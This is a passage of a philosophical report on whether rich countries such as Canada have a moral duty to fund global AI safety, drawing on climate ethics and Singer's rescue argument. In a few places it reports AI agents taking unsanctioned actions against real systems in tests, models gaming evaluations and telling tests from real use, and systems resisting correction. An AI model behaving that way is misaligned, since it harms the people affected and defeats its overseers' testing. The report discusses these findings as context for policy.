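# Do Developed Countries with Strong AI Talent Have a Moral Duty to Contribute to Global AI Safety?

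## What would it mean for a country to owe a contribution to AI safety?

AI safety is work to keep advanced AI from causing severe harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. The companies that build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier developers, are mostly American or Chinese, but their systems pose risks worldwide (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). Several other rich countries have money and skilled researchers that could help reduce those risks. Whether they owe that help to people beyond their borders is a question in international ethics that philosophers have written little about directly. Most of the relevant arguments come from older debates about foreign aid, global justice and the costs of climate change.

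Canada had to decide a case of this kind in 2026. Canadian research did much to shape the AI industry, but the biggest developers grew abroad (Forster, 2026, *Canada's place at the AI frontier*). On 16 September, the Canadian and German governments announced up to C$300 million for LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025 (LawZero, 2026). Canada's share is C$150 million and Germany's is €100 million (Yoon, 2026, *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?*). LawZero is building Scientist AI, a system for monitoring AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) and keeping them within limits. Canadians make up about 0.5% of the world's population, so if Scientist AI works, nearly everyone it protects will live in other countries. Most of the agents it monitors will also be other countries' products. Would Canada have wronged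 anyone by spending its share on hospitals instead?

### The terms and their edges

The definition of AI safety above is narrow. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, also counts work against biased systems and privacy violations. The narrow definition suits a question about duties across borders because it picks out the harms most likely to cross them. But even under this definition, some safety research also makes AI more capable. Better tools for seeing inside a model, for instance, can improve oversight of it and also help engineers build a stronger one. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox", and they warn of "safety-washing", or describing advances in capability in the language of safety. This overlap makes Canada's grant hard to classify, since it pays for research on guardrails as well as a new kind of AI model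 and computing infrastructure in Canada.

"Developed country" has no agreed definition. The International Monetary Fund lists South Korea and Singapore among the advanced economies, while the 1992 UN climate convention leaves both off its list of developed countries. A rule requiring developed countries to contribute to AI safety would therefore apply to both countries under the first list but to neither under the second.

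A country's AI talent pool is the people in it who can do advanced AI research and engineering, whoever employs them. Governments have a motive to count generously. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* says more than 150,000 people at over 3,500 companies are developing AI, and the companies it praises include one that maps soil for farmers. Few of those people could do research on how to control a frontier model. Some of the people who could do that research work in Canada for American employers, and the government can offer them incentives to do it but cannot assign them to it.

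Whether a country has "no frontier developer" depends on how the term is defined. Schwab and colleagues use a threshold from Californian law, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. On the published outside estimates they rely on, the Canadian company Cohere and the French company Mistral fall below it. They also count the United Kingdom as having no frontier developer, although Google DeepMind, which has an American parent, is based in London. A country's status can also change. On 29 October 2026 the Canadian government announced an investment of up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, which gave taxpayers a share of the company (Trinh, 2026, *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI*). Writers often call countries in Canada's position middle powers, a term for countries other than the United States and China that have real wealth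 or influence, though its definition varies by author.

### What a country can contribute

Money is the easiest contribution to see, and a government can spend it at home or through another country. In July 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) announced C$1 million from its AI safety institute for an alignment research project led by Britain's AI Security Institute. Both institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI and research its risks. Researchers are a separate contribution, because money cannot quickly produce more of them. Many of LawZero's staff have ties to Mila, the Quebec institute where Bengio first assembled the project, and a country without such an institute could not have hosted LawZero however much it spent.

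Governments can also test models. Canada's 2026 strategy sets aside C$50 million for its safety institute to assess new risks and audit AI systems, according to Quartz (2026). Other countries can use the knowledge such testing produces. For example, the British institute published an account of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people nineteen times in ten test runs, according to Schwab and colleagues.

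Middle powers have made less use of regulation than of any other contribution. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only 22 percent of the relevant provisions are in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the European Union legally requires developers to evaluate their models. These governments have mostly set up bodies that observe models but have no power to act on what they find.

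A country can also contribute through diplomacy, which costs less. In October 2026 Canada and Britain renewed a partnership on AI security (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026). A few weeks earlier the Canadian AI minister, Evan Solomon, had said that Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" (Karadeglija, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*, 2026). Such advocacy is easy to claim and its effects are hard to trace, but it can have specific aims. At a meeting in Venice in 2024, Chinese and Western scientists asked states to set up an international body of safety authorities to ensure that each country registers its advanced models and agrees on warning signs that trigger action. They also asked states to require independent audits of developers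 and to help finance research funds that would grow to a third of what the world spends on AI research and development (proposals printed in Gardels, *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*).

Lastly, a rich country can help poorer ones test and govern the AI that their people use. The case for doing so does not rest on charity alone, because Blomquist and colleagues argue that unsafe development anywhere can endanger everyone, much as an outbreak can spread from a country that cannot detect it.

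### Duty, generosity and good policy

An agent does wrong if it fails to carry out a moral duty, unless it has an adequate excuse. A generous act is good, but nobody has grounds for complaint if it is not done. A shrewd policy serves the interests of whoever adopts it. The same payment can fit all three descriptions, so the payment alone does not show whether anyone owed it.

Ottawa's stated reasons for the LawZero grant were mostly policy reasons. Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, quotes Solomon on the need to strengthen "Canada's sovereign AI capacity" and to have AI built safely and "on Canadian terms". The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) had named LawZero's work that February as a possible area of cooperation, under an agreement meant partly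 to reduce dependence on foreign technology. Canada could still have a duty to contribute, just as Kant's shopkeeper owes his customers correct change even though he gives it because honesty is good for business.

If a country owes a contribution to AI safety, that duty doesn't end just because contributing no longer serves the country's interests. Suppose that in 2029 Canadian officials conclude that LawZero brings Canada no jobs or independence, though its research still protects people abroad. If Canada funded LawZero only out of self-interest, the officials have every reason to end the grant. If the grant was generous, they may end it and still deserve thanks for what Canada gave. If Canada owed the grant, people abroad have a legitimate complaint when the money stops, and the Canadian government must justify its decision with more than a change of priorities.

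A duty to contribute to AI safety could plausibly leave countries some choice in how they meet it, with one funding research and another testing models. Philosophers call such duties imperfect. A person with a duty to be charitable, for example, may choose the charity and the occasion, but may not choose never to give. A weightier duty can also override the duty to contribute, so a government facing a famine at home does no wrong by suspending its AI safety grants.

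### Helping and not harming

Canada might owe a contribution to AI safety as a duty of aid or as a duty not to harm. A duty of aid requires a country to protect or help people it has not harmed. A duty not to harm requires it not to injure others or expose them to unjustified risk. Suppose a criminal uses an American company's model to shut down a hospital in Kenya. Canada played no part in the attack, so any protection it owed the hospital would be aid. Now suppose the model came from Cohere, the Canadian government owned part of the company, and Canadian law required no testing before release. Canada would then have helped expose the hospital to the risk, and a Kenyan could accuse it of failing in its duty not to harm.

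Most people think the duty not to harm is stricter than the duty to help. A passer-by can sometimes be excused from a rescue that would demand too much, but a driver cannot be excused for faulty brakes because repairs were expensive. Some philosophers doubt that the rich have any general duty to assist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* records this as an objection to charging countries by their wealth, because the method assumes a positive duty of assistance that critics do not accept. The same objection applies to AI. If it is right, a country with talent, money and no frontier developer may owe nothing, unless someone can trace part of the danger to that country's own research, investments or profits.

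A country can plausibly have obligations even though it is not a person with a conscience. The Canadian state, for example, has procedures for weighing reasons and acting on decisions, and it persists through changes of government. People already hold states to treaties and debts that earlier governments signed. If a state can owe money to bondholders, it seems that it could also owe a contribution to AI safety.

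When a country contributes to AI safety, its citizens pay, including those who voted against it. The LawZero grant comes to a little under C$4 for each person in Canada. On one account this is fair because the state itself bears the duty and its members share the cost, as shareholders do when a court fines their company. On another account the duty belongs to the citizens. Each of them ought to do a little to protect others, none of them can run a research laboratory alone, and taxation lets them act together. The difference matters for what a country did before its present citizens were born. If the state bears duties in its own right, it can owe something for those acts, which is how some writers on climate answer the complaint that past polluters are dead. That answer is much harder to give if the duty is the citizens' own. On either account the government has to divide the cost fairly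 at home, and it would be perverse to protect strangers by pushing poor Canadians below a decent standard of living.

### Why countries leave the work to others

The scientists who met in Venice called AI safety a global public good, meaning a benefit that reaches every country and that one country can enjoy without leaving less for others. A stable climate is the usual example. Blomquist and colleagues rightly distinguish the knowledge that safety work produces from its inputs, which are ordinary scarce goods. A researcher in Montreal cannot also be in Berlin, and a chip in use is not free for another job. But once somebody publishes a reliable way to stop an AI agent from deceiving its users, every country gains from its use.

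Free-riding means enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it. To see why it is attractive, suppose ten countries can each spend $100 million on safety research, and every $100 million spent is worth $30 million to each of the ten, whoever paid. One country's spending then produces $300 million of benefit in total, but that country gets back only $30 million, leaving it $70 million worse off than if it had kept its money.

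| How many of the other nine pay | Result for a country that pays | Result for a country that does not |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | +$200 million | +$270 million |
| Five | +$80 million | +$150 million |
| None | −$70 million | $0 |

Each country comes out $70 million ahead by not paying, whatever the others do. If all ten reason this way, nobody pays and each gets nothing, when each could have had $200 million. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Blomquist and colleagues think rivalry makes the dilemma worse in the case of AI, because a government may fear that its competitors will spend the money they save on offensive uses of the technology.

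Small changes to the numbers alter the result. If one large country gained $120 million from its own $100 million of research, it would pay even if nobody else did, without needing a moral argument. Paying would also be worthwhile for a country that expected a laboratory on its own soil to bring $80 million in side benefits, through jobs and technical independence. This may be why ministers defend safety grants by appealing to sovereignty. The example also assumes that every contribution adds the same amount. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety work needs only one breakthrough, which everyone can then copy, while other work is only as good as the most careless participant. Where a single breakthrough is enough, ten half-funded laboratories could be worse than one that is fully funded.

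The table shows why safety work may be underfunded, but showing that anyone does wrong requires a moral premise. One such premise is that it is unfair to take a benefit while others bear its cost, which applies only when others are in fact contributing. In the bottom row of the table, nobody contributes, so nobody is free-riding. A duty of aid would still apply there, because people in danger need protection whether or not anyone else is providing it.

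### Four questions from climate ethics

Calling AI safety a good for everyone can suggest that everyone is equally responsible for it. Blomquist and colleagues worry that the phrase could dilute the accountability of the leading developers and the states that host them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates four questions about climate to avoid a similar confusion, and these questions apply to AI with little difficulty.

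*Who should act?* For climate, the question is who should cut emissions and who should adapt. For AI, it is who should do the research, testing and regulation, which depends largely on skill and access. Canadian researchers can study how to monitor AI agents, for example, but their government cannot license a company in California.

The country that does the work need not be the one that pays for it. On climate, one might hold that developing countries should adopt clean technology and that others should pay for it. Canada's C$1 million for the British-led project is a similar arrangement, with one country paying and another organising the work. Poorer countries could benefit from this too. Kenya and Nigeria, according to Schwab and colleagues, are drafting some of the most demanding rules for AI providers in their sample, and a richer country could pay for the technical staff to enforce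 them. A poor country may even have no duty to act until it receives the money. There is also dispute over whether the money should come from those who caused the problem, those who gained from it, or those who can best afford it.

A second-order responsibility, as philosophers call it, is a responsibility to get others to meet their own. For a country without a frontier developer, this may be most of what it can do, through diplomacy, government purchasing and conditions on access to its market. A country may also have a duty not to undermine other people's efforts, which its government would breach by offering lax rules to lure developers away from stricter countries. How much pressure a middle power can exert is disputed. Schwab and colleagues describe the sceptical view of the analyst Anton Leicht, who holds that such countries' domestic laws were never going to constrain frontier developers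 much, and that these countries would do better to govern how AI is used.

This report asks about developed countries, but companies and individual researchers may also have duties to contribute to AI safety. A Canadian duty to help would not reduce what an American developer owes. The case for individual duties may even be stronger here than in the climate debate, where some philosophers doubt that one person's emissions make any difference. Few people can do frontier safety research, so where one of them chooses to work could matter.

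The comparison with climate change fails on measurement. A tonne of carbon dioxide from Calgary warms the planet as much as a tonne from Shanghai, so each country's share of total emissions can be calculated. Scientists can also estimate how much the world may still emit; the encyclopedia cites a figure, now several years old, of about 420 billion tonnes for a two-in-three chance of keeping warming within 1.5°C. Negotiators can then argue over how to divide that amount. AI risk has no such unit. The computing power used to train a model measures its size, but one model may be far more dangerous than another of the same size. The danger also comes from very few places. If every Canadian stopped using AI tomorrow, a model in training in California would be as dangerous as before, whereas halving every Canadian's emissions would slightly reduce warming. So a country like Canada has almost no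 risk of its own to cut, and most of what it could owe is help in reducing a risk that other countries' companies create.

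## Does being able to help create a duty to help?

A country that builds no dangerous AI might still owe help with the danger, simply because it is able to give some. The argument runs as follows:

1. Advanced AI threatens grave harm to people all over the world.
2. Some developed countries can make that harm less likely.
3. Doing so would cost them only a moderate amount.
4. Whoever can prevent grave harm at moderate cost ought to do so.
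5. Therefore, those countries ought to help make AI safer.

The premises don't depend on who built AI or who profits from it, so the conclusion could bind Finland as much as the United States. But the argument has a gap, because premise 4 is about preventing harm and premise 2 is only that a country can make harm less likely. Someone who pulls a drowning child out of a pond prevents a death, whereas a government that funds research on controlling AI agents has some chance, perhaps a small one, of averting a disaster that might never have happened anyway.

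Premise 4 therefore has to cover reductions in risk as well. Most people accept a duty to reduce risk in ordinary cases. If a town council knows that children play beside a flooded quarry, it ought to put up a fence even though no child is in the water. How much it ought to spend depends on how likely a child is to fall in and how well a fence would work. The likelihood of harm and the effectiveness of a safeguard are much harder to judge for AI than for a quarry.

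### From one rescuer to many

Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), written about the nine million refugees from East Bengal, defends two versions of the principle behind premise 4. On the strong version, we ought to prevent something bad whenever we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. The weak version requires us to prevent only very bad things, and only when we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Even the weak version requires us to save a drowning child if we would only muddy our clothes, because the child's death would be very bad and muddy clothes are morally insignificant.

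Singer thought the weak version was enough for his purposes, but it is too weak for a government budget, because almost any public money could instead prevent some other morally significant loss. Canada's C$150 million share of the LawZero grant, for example, could pay for a great many nurses. Premise 4 falls between Singer's two versions, since it requires help even at a morally significant cost, as long as the cost is moderate and the harm is grave. The pond example doesn't establish a principle that strong. A better test is a rescue that would cost the rescuer a month's wages, and most people would probably say that he still ought to go in.

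On Singer's view, the number of other people who could help doesn't affect your duty to help. A child drowning in a pond needs rescuing just as badly if five other adults are doing nothing. What others actually give does matter, because those who give later know how much is still needed. By this reasoning, Canada can't excuse itself by pointing out that Japan could have funded LawZero, though Canada could reasonably give less if Japan had already done so.

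A duty based on ability falls on every capable country but doesn't settle which should go first, a serious omission among states. Miller (2007), in *The Responsibility to Protect Human Rights*, compares states to bystanders when someone collapses in the street. Studies of such cases have found that the more people are present, the less likely anyone is to help. Each takes the others' inaction as a sign that nothing much is wrong, and if the victim dies, nobody in particular is to blame. An authority, such as a police officer, can solve the problem by assigning tasks. Otherwise the bystanders need a shared norm that picks out who should act. States need such a norm for AI safety research because no international body can order Germany or Japan to do it. Miller (2008), in *Global Justice and Climate Change*, similarly warns that if the duty to limit emissions belongs to humanity collectively,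 everyone can pass it on to someone else.

One candidate for the norm is that you should protect those who are most vulnerable to your choices. In *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities*, an article first published in 1985, Goodin (2014) argues that our special responsibilities to family, friends and compatriots come from this norm. Goodin thinks we have these responsibilities because those people depend on us, whereas the usual view traces them to commitments we have made, and strangers can depend on us too.

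If duties follow from vulnerability, the duty to contribute to AI safety falls first on the United States and China. A hospital in Nairobi is far more vulnerable to decisions in San Francisco or Washington than to anything Ottawa does. It depends on Canada only where Canada's choice would change the outcome, as it would if a promising project in Montreal had no other likely funder. If ten countries could each fund the project, the hospital depends on none of them in particular, but it would be absurd to conclude that none of them has a duty. Goodin's answer, in *Protecting the Vulnerable*, is that people can be vulnerable to a group. The group then has a responsibility to organise a scheme that protects them, and its members have a responsibility to play their parts. On this account, a capable country has to help set up the arrangement that decides who pays, as well as contribute money.

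In his 2001 article *Distributing Responsibilities*, David Miller treated ability to help as only one of several grounds for responsibility. He also noted that it mixes how effectively someone can help with how burdensome helping would be for them. The strongest swimmer on a beach may be afraid of the water, while a slightly weaker swimmer could do the rescue with much less distress. *The Capacity to Aid* (2019), a blog essay that discusses the passage, objects that the burden has nothing to do with capacity. It argues that a bystander in work clothes and another in a swimsuit have the same capacity to save a child and equally strong obligations to do it.

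That seems right about clothes only because clothes are trivial. Suppose Estonia and Germany could run equally good laboratories for testing AI. The same bill would take roughly a hundred times as large a share of Estonia's national income as of Germany's, and it would be strange to treat the two countries as equally placed to pay it. This difference has to affect who should act, whether or not we call it a difference in capacity.

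Miller thinks someone has to act. Brooks (2011), in *Rethinking Remedial Responsibilities*, quotes him as saying that it is "morally intolerable" to let suffering continue when somebody could relieve it. Collins, in *Distributing States' Duties*, builds on Miller's list of grounds by treating them as reasons that add up. Suppose a mountaineer is injured, and one of his teammates is his sister, is very strong, and caused the accident. She has three reasons to help him down, and together they could amount to a duty even if none would be enough alone. A country's ability to reduce AI risk might likewise be too weak a reason by itself, but enough when combined with others.

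Collins also suggests that cost may weaken a duty based on capacity more than it weakens one based on blame. If so, premise 3 matters a great deal here, because a country whose duty rests only on its ability to help could object to a smaller expense than a country that is to blame.

Her account also bears on who within the country should pay. If the United Kingdom has a duty to treat climate refugees because it is able to, that duty comes from the country's ability to train and pay doctors. Taxpayers should therefore bear the cost, with the wealthy paying more, rather than the doctors themselves. Similarly, a Canadian duty based on capacity would not require machine-learning researchers in Montreal to work for less than the going rate.

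### How grave is the threat?

The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is the broadest government-sponsored assessment of AI safety. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It describes harms that are already happening, such as fraud and cyberattacks by criminals and state-linked groups using AI tools. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Testing has also become less reliable, because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Developers could therefore miss a dangerous capability.

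The evidence for the worst outcomes is indirect. Nobody has yet seen a pandemic that AI helped to start, or an AI system that humans permanently lost control of. Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may lock in measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people unprotected. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues thought it plausible that progress would slow down before 2030, continue at its current rate, or speed up sharply if AI began to accelerate AI research. Fast progress during the rest of 2026 makes an early slowdown less likely, but it doesn't show how dangerous the resulting systems will be.

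Forecasts of AI catastrophe vary widely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by Karger and colleagues, AI specialists gave a median of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100, while superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. These figures are old for such a fast-moving field, and they are hard to check because nobody has a track record in predicting human extinction.

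Sceptics such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI behind the higher estimates. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. They expect people to keep control by fairly ordinary means, such as auditing and limits on what systems can access. They also think that drastic measures against speculative dangers, such as confining advanced AI to a few companies, could make society more fragile. Kapoor helped write the 2026 safety report, and Narayanan was a senior adviser to it, as was Geoffrey Hinton, who in December 2024 put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20%.

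Premise 1 can hold despite most of this disagreement, because it requires a threat of grave harm, not necessarily extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor take misuse seriously and want governments to invest in resilience, for example by strengthening the defences an attacker would have to get through. If they are right, a capable country may still owe a contribution, but it should probably spend more of it on protecting hospitals and power grids and less on research into controlling superhuman systems.

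### Acting without a probability

When estimates range from less than half a percent to 20%, no one should trust their average. One response is to calculate expected value anyway, multiplying each outcome's value by its best available probability. Henry Shue, a philosopher who has written extensively on climate change, offers an alternative that doesn't need a precise probability. He thinks we should act urgently against a danger if it meets three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes in full. The possible losses must be massive. Their likelihood must be significant, which he considers it to be if we understand well how the losses would happen and the conditions for them are accumulating. Prevention must not cost too much, given the size of the possible losses and the other important demands on our resources. If all three conditions hold, Shue says we should keep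 making the losses less likely until further efforts would cost too much.

AI meets the condition of massive loss. A pandemic engineered using AI could kill many millions of people, and permanently losing control of AI could be worse.

How well the mechanism is understood depends on the danger. For biological attacks, it is largely well understood. Some people want to kill on a large scale but don't know how, a model could supply some of the missing knowledge, and biologists understand how pathogens spread. But it is still unclear how much a model's advice would help someone without laboratory skills.

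Loss of control is a harder case because, by Shue's standard, its mechanism is only partly understood. The usual account is that developers train systems by rewarding behaviour that scores well, that a system can learn from this to pursue something its developers didn't intend, and that a capable enough system would resist correction. Researchers have observed parts of this process. Models exploit loopholes in tests, and agents in the British institute's trials have taken unsanctioned actions against real systems. But the step from such behaviour to a lasting loss of human control rests on argument, without an equivalent of the physics that connects carbon dioxide to warming.

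Shue's condition that the mechanism be known is meant to stop people from demanding large sums to prevent any disaster they can imagine. Our poor understanding of AI may be part of what makes it dangerous, but it can't replace this condition, because the same reasoning would justify urgent action against anything we understand badly.

The conditions for both dangers seem to be building up. Systems are becoming more capable and autonomous, and developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres.

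Research and testing cost little compared with the possible losses from an AI disaster, whereas halting the development of advanced AI could mean giving up or delaying new medicines and much else. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposes that we concentrate on avoiding the worst outcome only if, among other conditions, we care little about what we could gain above a guaranteed minimum. A ban on advanced AI would probably fail this test, but a grant for safety research would pass because it requires giving up very little. The precautionary case therefore supports funding research and testing well before it supports stopping AI, although someone who thinks disaster is both likely and near could reasonably want both.

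### What one country's money can buy

Canada's C$150 million share of the LawZero grant is about 0.005% of what its economy produces in a year. In 1971, Singer compared Britain's aid to the Bengal refugees with its spending on the Concorde airliner. Britain had given the refugees £14.75 million, more than most countries had, but it had already spent over £275 million developing Concorde. Similarly, Canada's recent investment of up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere is more than ten times its share of the LawZero grant. The two sums aren't strictly comparable, since Canada may get the Cohere money back with a profit. Still, a government that can find the larger sum can hardly say it can't afford the smaller one.

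It is less clear that the money will make anyone safer. The research could fail, it could help engineers to build more powerful models, or the leading developers could ignore it. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI will cause a disaster that kills 80 million people, about one in every hundred alive. The expected number of deaths is then 800,000. What C$150 million achieves depends on how much of that risk it removes:

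| Share of the risk removed | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 8 | C$19 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80 | C$1.9 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 800 | C$190,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 8,000 | C$19,000 |

When Canadian officials assess safety regulations, they commonly value preventing one death at several million dollars. By that standard, the grant is worthwhile if it removes one ten-thousandth of the risk but not if it removes only a hundred-thousandth. Nobody knows which row of the table is closest to the truth. This uncertainty is the weakest point in the argument from capacity, so a government that relies on the argument should choose projects that could plausibly change what the leading developers do.

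AI safety compares less well with other ways of helping. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimates that the best malaria programmes save a life for roughly US$5,000, or about C$7,000. Even the bottom row of the table, which uses invented numbers, doesn't match that. If a country's duty is to prevent as much harm as it can with a given sum, it might have to fund malaria programmes first. Advocates of AI safety can reply that the risk may be far higher than 1%, or the disaster far larger, but then the duty to work on AI in particular depends on estimates about which experts disagree by a factor of ten or more.

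### Four objections to the argument

A possible AI disaster differs from the case of the drowning child in three ways. First, we can see the child, but we can't identify the disaster's victims. That shouldn't matter much, because if a disaster happens in 2031, the people it kills will be just as real as the child, and most of them are alive now. Second, the child will certainly die without help, whereas the disaster may never happen. That does matter, but we can allow for it by spending less on less likely dangers, as the council does with its fence. Third, a rescuer can see whether the child is breathing, while Canadian officials may never find out whether LawZero prevented anything. They could keep funding useless work without knowing it, so a duty to fund safety research should include a duty to check, as far as possible, whether it is doing any good.

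Other critics say that Singer's principle demands too much. The strong version requires us to keep giving until giving more would cause us as much suffering as it would relieve, and Singer accepts that most of us would have to change our lives completely. He thinks this shows that our ordinary standards are too low, and doesn't regard it as an objection. He also considers a worry he finds in Henry Sidgwick and J. O. Urmson, that people will give up on morality altogether if it is too demanding. He replies that what people are willing to do depends heavily on what those around them do and expect.

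Premise 4 requires only a moderate cost, but this avoids the most extreme demands only if the limit applies to everything a country does for others. A rich country could reduce dozens of grave dangers at moderate cost each, and the total could be crushing. Once the total is limited, work on AI safety has to compete with work on famine, pandemics and malaria. The argument therefore shows more convincingly that rich countries must help somebody than that they must help with AI.

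Another complaint is that basing the duty on capacity can be unfair. The argument from capacity leads naturally to the ability-to-pay principle, that those with more resources should bear more of the cost of a shared problem. Governments have accepted something like this for climate change. Jones (2023) explains in *Beyond 'Error and Terror'* that the 1992 climate convention refers to countries' "respective capabilities" as well as their differing responsibilities. But if ability alone determines who pays, Norway could end up paying for a danger that Californian companies create and profit from. In *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, Brooks makes a similar objection to Miller's theory, that it may let states escape responsibility for suffering they caused.

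The best reply is that a country can pay now without bearing the cost in the end. An ambulance crew treats the injured before anyone has established who caused the crash, and the careless driver's insurer may pay later. Similarly, Norway could fund research today and still hold that those who caused the danger, or gained from it, owe more. This reply is incomplete because there is no insurer to collect from, and Norway may never get its money back. Developers also have less reason to be careful if rich bystanders always pay. Ability to pay is a good guide to who should step in when those responsible have not, but not to who should have paid in the first place.

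Libertarians reject the argument more fundamentally, since they deny that anyone may force us to help strangers. Anglo-American common law has traditionally been similar. *The Case Against a Duty to Rescue* (2015) explains that courts have distinguished between injuring someone and failing to help, and have refused to impose a general duty to aid strangers, however great the need. But Quebec's charter of rights and Germany's criminal code both require people to help in some emergencies. Even where the law requires no rescue, a person who walks past a drowning child may be acting very wrongly.

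A libertarian can agree with that last point and still object to the LawZero grant. Even if each Canadian ought to contribute, the government contributes by taxing them whether they agree or not. In his work on human rights, Miller addresses this problem by imagining citizens deciding in advance which kinds of international aid to authorise. They might well agree to help the victims of floods and famines, because their own region could be next and the cost is moderate. They would be much more reluctant to authorise military interventions, which can be very costly and from which they would not expect to benefit. AI safety is closer to flood relief, because Canadians are exposed to the danger too and the grant costs each of them very little.

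This argument relies on an agreement that people would make but haven't made, so it won't satisfy a strict libertarian. But a strict libertarian would also oppose taxing people to pay for other people's hospital treatment. A government that already taxes people for this and funds foreign aid can't consistently use the libertarian objection against AI safety alone.

### Do future generations need to count?

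The argument from capacity does not depend on the interests of future people. Much of the writing on existential risk, meaning risks of human extinction or permanent collapse, appeals to the enormous number of people who could live in the future. But if there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that AI will kill everyone in the next few decades, the expected loss is about eight million people who are alive today. Climate ethics relies more on duties to the future, because carbon dioxide emitted now will keep warming the planet long after everyone alive today has died. Most of the AI disasters that forecasters worry about would come much sooner. Even if the sceptics are right that AI will take decades to transform society, a disaster in 2060 would strike billions of people who have already been born.

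This is fortunate for the argument, because duties to future people raise difficult problems. One is the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous. Large decisions about technology affect who meets whom and when they have children, and therefore who will exist. If people born after a reckless decision about AI would not have existed without it, it is hard to say that the decision made them worse off. A common reply is that justice requires us to leave future people with a decent standard of living, whoever they turn out to be. This explains why it would be wrong to leave them a damaged world in which they live badly, but not why extinction would be wrong, since nobody would then be living below any standard. To count the loss of future generations, we have to claim that it is bad if good lives never begin, and many philosophers reject this.

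People who believe that future lives count too will think far more is at stake. They need not think rich countries have a different kind of duty, because the threat to people alive today is already grave. The bigger change is in how AI safety compares with other causes. Malaria nets may save more people alive today per dollar than AI safety work does, but if trillions of future lives also count, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could outweigh that advantage.

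## Does AI expertise create a duty that wealth alone does not?

A country can help make AI safer with its money or with its researchers, and it may have much more of one than the other. Japan's economy is nearly twice the size of Canada's, but Canada has about five times as many people who publish AI research or create new AI systems. If Japan could quickly turn its money into research, Canada's lead in researchers would hardly matter. Whether expertise creates a duty of its own therefore depends on how far money can replace it.

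### Where the researchers work and where they come from

Nobody has a full count of the world's AI researchers, and the available datasets measure different things. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's HAI institute, uses data from the company Zeki, which identifies people by visible output such as papers, datasets and models. *AI safety*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), counts papers instead of people and credits a country with a paper if at least one author works for an organisation there.

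| Country | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Per 100,000 people | AI safety papers, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | 65 | 11,829 |
| India | 50,460 | 3 | 2,327 |
| Germany | 48,520 | 58 | 2,588 |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | 50 | 2,471 |
| Canada | 31,450 | 76 | 1,486 |
| France | 18,820 | 27 | 1,159 |
| Australia | 14,540 | 53 | 1,186 |
| Japan | 6,280 | 5 | 931 |
| China | no data | no data | 6,772 |

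The per-capita figures for India and Japan come from dividing Zeki's totals by population. Switzerland and Singapore have the highest concentrations, at about 110 per 100,000.

Neither dataset counts the people who could do research on controlling a frontier model. Zeki's total for Canada is a fifth of the Canadian government's count, but it still includes anyone who publishes on topics such as reading X-rays by computer. ETO uses a very broad definition of AI safety and omits papers published only in Chinese and unpublished company research. Even so, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which uses data up to 2023, puts safety at only about 2% of AI research.

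*Talent in, Talent out* (Pal, Schneider and Lazzaroni, 2026) comes closer to measuring the relevant group. It uses the professional profiles of 1.6 million technical AI workers outside China and separates people who build or study advanced systems from ordinary software and data staff. In Germany, it counts over 17,000 of these specialists and more than 75,000 software and data professionals.

The best evidence for China comes from conference papers. In *China’s lead in the battle for AI talent*, The Economist traced the careers of almost 4,000 authors from a random sample of papers at the December 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, the largest AI conference. About 37% worked for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones. These figures probably understate American strength because, as The Economist acknowledges, many of the best researchers in the United States work for companies that publish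 little.

None of these datasets records where researchers were born. Analysts usually use the country of a person's first degree as a rough substitute, since few undergraduates study abroad. By that measure, half of the NeurIPS authors in 2025 came from China, up from 29% in 2019. Among those working in the United States, about 35% had a first degree from China, roughly as many as had an American one. People who move to the United States tend to stay. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) tracked 100 researchers with Chinese first degrees who had worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had moved to Chinese ones.

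### A doctor and a rich bystander

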